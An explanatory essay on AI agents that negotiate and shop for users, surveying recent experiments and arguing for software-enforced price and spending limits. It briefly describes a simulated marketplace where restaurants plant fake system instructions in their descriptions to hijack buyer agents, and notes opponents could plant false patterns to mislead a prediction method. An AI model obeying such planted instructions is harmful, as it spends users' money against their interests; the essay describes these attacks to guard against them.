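A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text, and an agent built on one acts by writing messages and operating other software. By late 2026, ordinary people were using such agents to buy things. On 2 December, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. A Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases through any accounts its user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Its rivals include Meta's Muse and an agent from the startup Instinct. Businesses also use agents to negotiate. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart uses them for small contracts with thousands of suppliers.

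An agent like this often deals with another company's agent, whose instructions it cannot see. The models behind Dots are newer than those in the experiments below.

### What changes when actions are text

The rules of poker list every legal action, but a language-model agent and its counterpart can write anything. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* that in free conversation it may be unclear whether a price is a binding offer, a suggestion or a reference to the market. Unlike a poker bet, a message can also rewrite the strategy of the agent that reads it. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) includes simulated restaurants that attempt this through prompt injection, by putting a fake system instruction to choose them in their descriptions.

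Payoffs are rarely written down either. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the company's AI model, Claude, interviewed employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, then traded for them. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

A game can't be solved without a list of actions and a payoff for each outcome. Liang and Xu compared their agents with an equilibrium, but in a simplified contract negotiation where the prompts supplied the payoff formulas and the probabilities of high and low demand.

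### A floor that software can enforce

Even so, an agent can often guarantee itself a minimum payoff. A buyer's reservation price $b$ is the most the buyer will pay. The buyer's payoff is $b-p$ if it buys at price $p$ and 0 if there is no deal. A buyer who never pays more than $b$ and can always walk away therefore gets at least 0, even without knowing anything about the seller. No strategy guarantees more, because the seller might refuse every offer, so the buyer's security value is 0.

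A short ordinary program can enforce the limit if it separates conversation from commitments. The agent can write anything, but it can commit to a purchase only by sending a price to the program, which rejects anything above $b$. Bergemann and colleagues built a simulator with separate commands for sending a message, making an offer and quitting, although it recorded violations instead of blocking them. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports that structured protocols also led to better outcomes than unstructured chat.

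A reservation price protects the buyer only if the goods are as expected. In *Magentic Marketplace*, a customer who pays for a meal at a restaurant without the required parking gets no value from it and loses the whole price. An overall spending limit is cruder but caps such losses. With a limit of $100, the user cannot lose more than $100, however many bad purchases the agent makes. The limit has to apply to the total because an agent can also buy too often, as one small model in that study did, with no apparent criteria for choosing.

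A firm offer from someone else raises the minimum gain an agent can guarantee. If an item is worth $500 to the buyer and another seller has promised it for $420, the buyer can guarantee a gain of $80. But agents may not look for such offers. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) finds that leading models, when selling, fixate on the bids they already have instead of investigating other buyers.

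### A wrong belief about the seller

Suppose a used laptop is worth $500 to its buyer, and the seller would accept any price from $350 up. The buyer's agent estimates the lowest price the seller would accept and makes one final offer $10 above that estimate. If the offer exceeds a limit enforced by software, the agent offers the limit instead.

| What the agent believes | Buyer's gain without a limit | Buyer's gain with a $500 limit |
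|---|---|---|
| The seller would take $350 (correct) | $140 | $140 |
| The seller has another offer of $560 (false) | −$70 | $0 |
| The seller would take $300 (false) | $0 | $0 |

Compared with a correct belief, wrongly believing in the rival offer costs the buyer $210 without the limit and $140 with it. The limit prevents the loss, but the agent still misses the bargain. The limit makes no difference in the last case, where the agent offers $310 and the seller refuses.

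A lower limit gives more protection but rules out some good deals. Suppose the seller's lowest price is equally likely to be anywhere between $300 and $600. If that price is within the limit, a perfect negotiator pays exactly that price, while a very poor one pays the full limit.

| Limit | Average gain, perfect negotiator | Average gain, very poor negotiator |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | $67 | $0 |
| $450 | $63 | $25 |
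| $400 | $50 | $33 |
| $350 | $29 | $25 |

Lowering the limit from $500 to $400 reduces the perfect negotiator's gain by a quarter, but the very poor negotiator gains nothing unless the limit is below the laptop's value. The right limit therefore depends partly on how well the agent bargains.

### Limits written into the prompt

Writing the limit into the agent's instructions is simpler, but models sometimes ignore it. In a 2025 study, *The Automated but Risky Game*, buyers' agents accepted deals above their budgets. They also overpaid when the budget was generous, often after the seller asked early on how much they could spend.

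Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and found that more capable models were less likely to accept contracts that lost money for one side. The weakest tier accepted such contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle tier in 0.6% and the top tier in 0.0%. Liang and Xu conclude that weaker models need an automatic profit check.

An agent that rarely fails on average can still have a serious weakness against one kind of counterpart. Bergemann and colleagues had five models from 2025 play both roles against one another and themselves in 15,000 negotiations. They prohibited the agents from making deals at a loss and told them to check each price step by step. In a third of the negotiations, the buyer's limit was below the seller's, so any deal would have cost someone money. In these cases, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 sold at a loss 2.3% of the time on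 average, but 11.5% of the time against o3, a stronger bargainer from the same company. Because the average covers five opponents, that one pairing accounts for all of it, and a test without o3 would have found almost no sales at a loss. KataGo similarly looked safe until someone trained an attacker against it.

### Stronger and weaker negotiators

Agents that avoid losses can still differ in how much of the possible gain they capture. When a profitable deal existed, o3 captured 77% of the gain as a seller and 47% as a buyer in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament. As a seller, it opened at about three times its lowest acceptable price and then made large concessions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded the fastest of any buyer and got only 24% of the gain. Conceding quickly didn't help it reach agreement either, since it had the lowest deal rate of any buyer, 86% compared with 98% for o3.

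In *Project Deal*, Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each and had AI agents trade their real belongings for them, without letting the employees intervene. It ran four versions of the same market. The version whose deals were carried out produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the others, Anthropic randomly assigned each person's agent either Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the time, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought it for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

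People barely noticed the difference and rated the deals as equally fair. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the Haiku results. This limits how well human approval can protect users from bad deals. Dots ask for approval before sensitive actions (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). A user would probably stop a purchase that was far over budget, but might approve one at a merely poor price.

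A stronger model doesn't always get the larger share when the two sides use different companies' models. In Liang and Xu's experiment, when models bargained with themselves, buyers got 40% of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. Qwen's top model was the weakest seller against the other companies' top models, keeping only 27%. These differences persisted when Liang and Xu restricted the agents' messages. An agent that could recognise its counterpart's model would therefore have a list of opponent types, like those in the section on opponent modelling, though the list would need updating with every new release.

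Specialised programs can still beat smaller language models. De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026), in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, simulated a freight market in which shippers and carriers negotiated prices and a matching procedure then paired them. The rules enforced price limits, and shippers could decline a match that would lose them money. Nine language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters lost to the two strongest specialised programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. Part of the problem was hardware. One model found a match only 2.5% of the time because its answers took longer than the 90 seconds allowed. The result is weak evidence of how the much larger models in commercial agents would perform.

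The same tournament showed a weakness in testing negotiators one pair at a time. A specialised program trained only in isolated negotiations, playing as a carrier, found a match 62% of the time in a balanced market but 16% of the time when shippers were scarce and it had to compete for them.

### Older experiments with prompts and repeated games

In the first large competition between language-model negotiators, 253 people wrote instructions for agents, which then negotiated with each other about 120,000 times. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so only the instructions differed. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, found that agents with warm instructions reached more deals but claimed less value in each one, while dominant agents claimed more.

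By contrast, Anthropic found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices after controlling for those users' higher asking prices. With only 69 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Instructions clearly mattered in Liang and Xu's experiment, where the stated cost of delay influenced the split more than anything else they varied.

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play repeated games with two actions per player. GPT-4 did well in the prisoner's dilemma, but kept defecting after the other player defected once. In Powers and Shoham's version of the game, one accidental defection in round 10 of 100 would then leave both players with 1 a round instead of 3 for the last 90 rounds. GPT-4 also failed to take turns in a game where both players want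 to choose the same option but each prefers a different one. These models are several generations old, so the results are mainly useful as a list of behaviours to check for in new ones.

### Too many offers

In a marketplace, an agent faces many unknown counterparts at once. In Bansal and colleagues' larger simulated market, agents for 100 customers looked for restaurants or contractors among 300 businesses, each with its own agent. When the search tool supplied the three best matches, the strongest models came close to the best possible result for customers. With ordinary search, the leading models still did better than simply choosing the cheapest restaurant that served the right dishes and ignoring its other features.

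Customers' total gains fell when the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have worsened its result. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw, and all of them tended to accept the first proposal they received, so responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer. A price limit doesn't correct this bias, but software could also require a minimum number of quotes before the agent pays.

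### Does better prediction help?

Knowing what a counterpart wants doesn't guarantee a better deal. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of one large model negotiate the sale of a car with ten terms, including price, colour and warranty. In some negotiations, they gave one side a ranked list of the other's priorities. Telling the seller the buyer's priorities raised the buyer's average score by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044, on a scale from 0 (the walk-away point) to 1 (the ideal contract). The seller's loss is small enough that chance could explain it, but there is no sign of the expected gain.

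The sellers understood the information, since their written reasoning identified the buyer's priorities, but they gave the buyer what it wanted without asking for much in return. The final price depended far more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. Requiring both sides to name a concession and a demand before each offer didn't make the agreements more efficient.

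Structured opponent modelling (SOM) ties predictions more closely to decisions. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SOM*, have a language model build a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show what might influence the opponent's next action. It works as follows:

1. At the start, an arrow leads from everything the agent can observe directly to the opponent's action.
2. After each action, the model writes down a possible explanation. In a number-guessing game, for example, the opponent might use the last average to estimate the next one and then choose a number below it.
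3. The model turns this explanation into a chain of arrows with an intermediate step, such as "estimate of the next average". If the graph already contains an equivalent step, the program adds one to that step's count.
4. The program keeps the two intermediate steps with the highest counts and deletes the rest.

To predict the opponent's next action, the model works through the graph from observations to action, filling in one step at a time. Each prompt includes similar examples from earlier rounds against the same opponent. SOM saves the model's reasoning as an example only when it led to a correct prediction. The agent chooses its own action based on the prediction.

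In the main test, five players each chose a number from 1 to 100, and whoever came closest to 80% of the average won. One player used the method being tested, and the other four used a standard prompt asking the model to reason step by step. All five ran on GPT-4o.

| Version | Average prediction error | Share of rounds won |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 43.0% | 4% |
| Graph with direct arrows only | 30.4% | 19% |
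| Intermediate steps added | 27.1% | 51% |
| Rare steps deleted | 26.9% | 54% |
| Saved examples added (full SOM) | 25.3% | 61% |

Adding intermediate steps reduced the prediction error by 3.3 percentage points but raised the share of rounds won by 32 points. Average error is therefore a poor measure of how useful a prediction is, especially in a game where only the closest number wins. The last two improvements are small compared with the variation in the full version's results, which is about 11 points either way.

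In a second game, players bid for water to stay alive for up to ten rounds. SOM survived an average of 7.8 rounds across all types of opponent, compared with 5.1 for plain prompting. These gains required a lot of computation. In the number game, SOM used about 97,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per game while building its graph and 36,000 once the graph was fixed. Plain prompting used 4,400.

Cao and colleagues didn't measure whether better prediction reduced worst-case losses. They reported average results against ordinary prompting methods and SOM itself, and didn't train an opponent to exploit SOM. In the auction, SOM did worst against copies of itself, surviving only 4.9 rounds. An agent that reasoned explicitly about what the others expected it to do lasted 6.1 rounds against the same opponents. The car experiment can't show whether better prediction reduces worst-case losses either,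 because its rules required every agreement to be better than walking away.

An opponent could also mislead SOM by planting a false pattern, because SOM would save its correct predictions of that pattern as examples. A spending limit would still cap the loss, because the limit doesn't depend on SOM's predictions.
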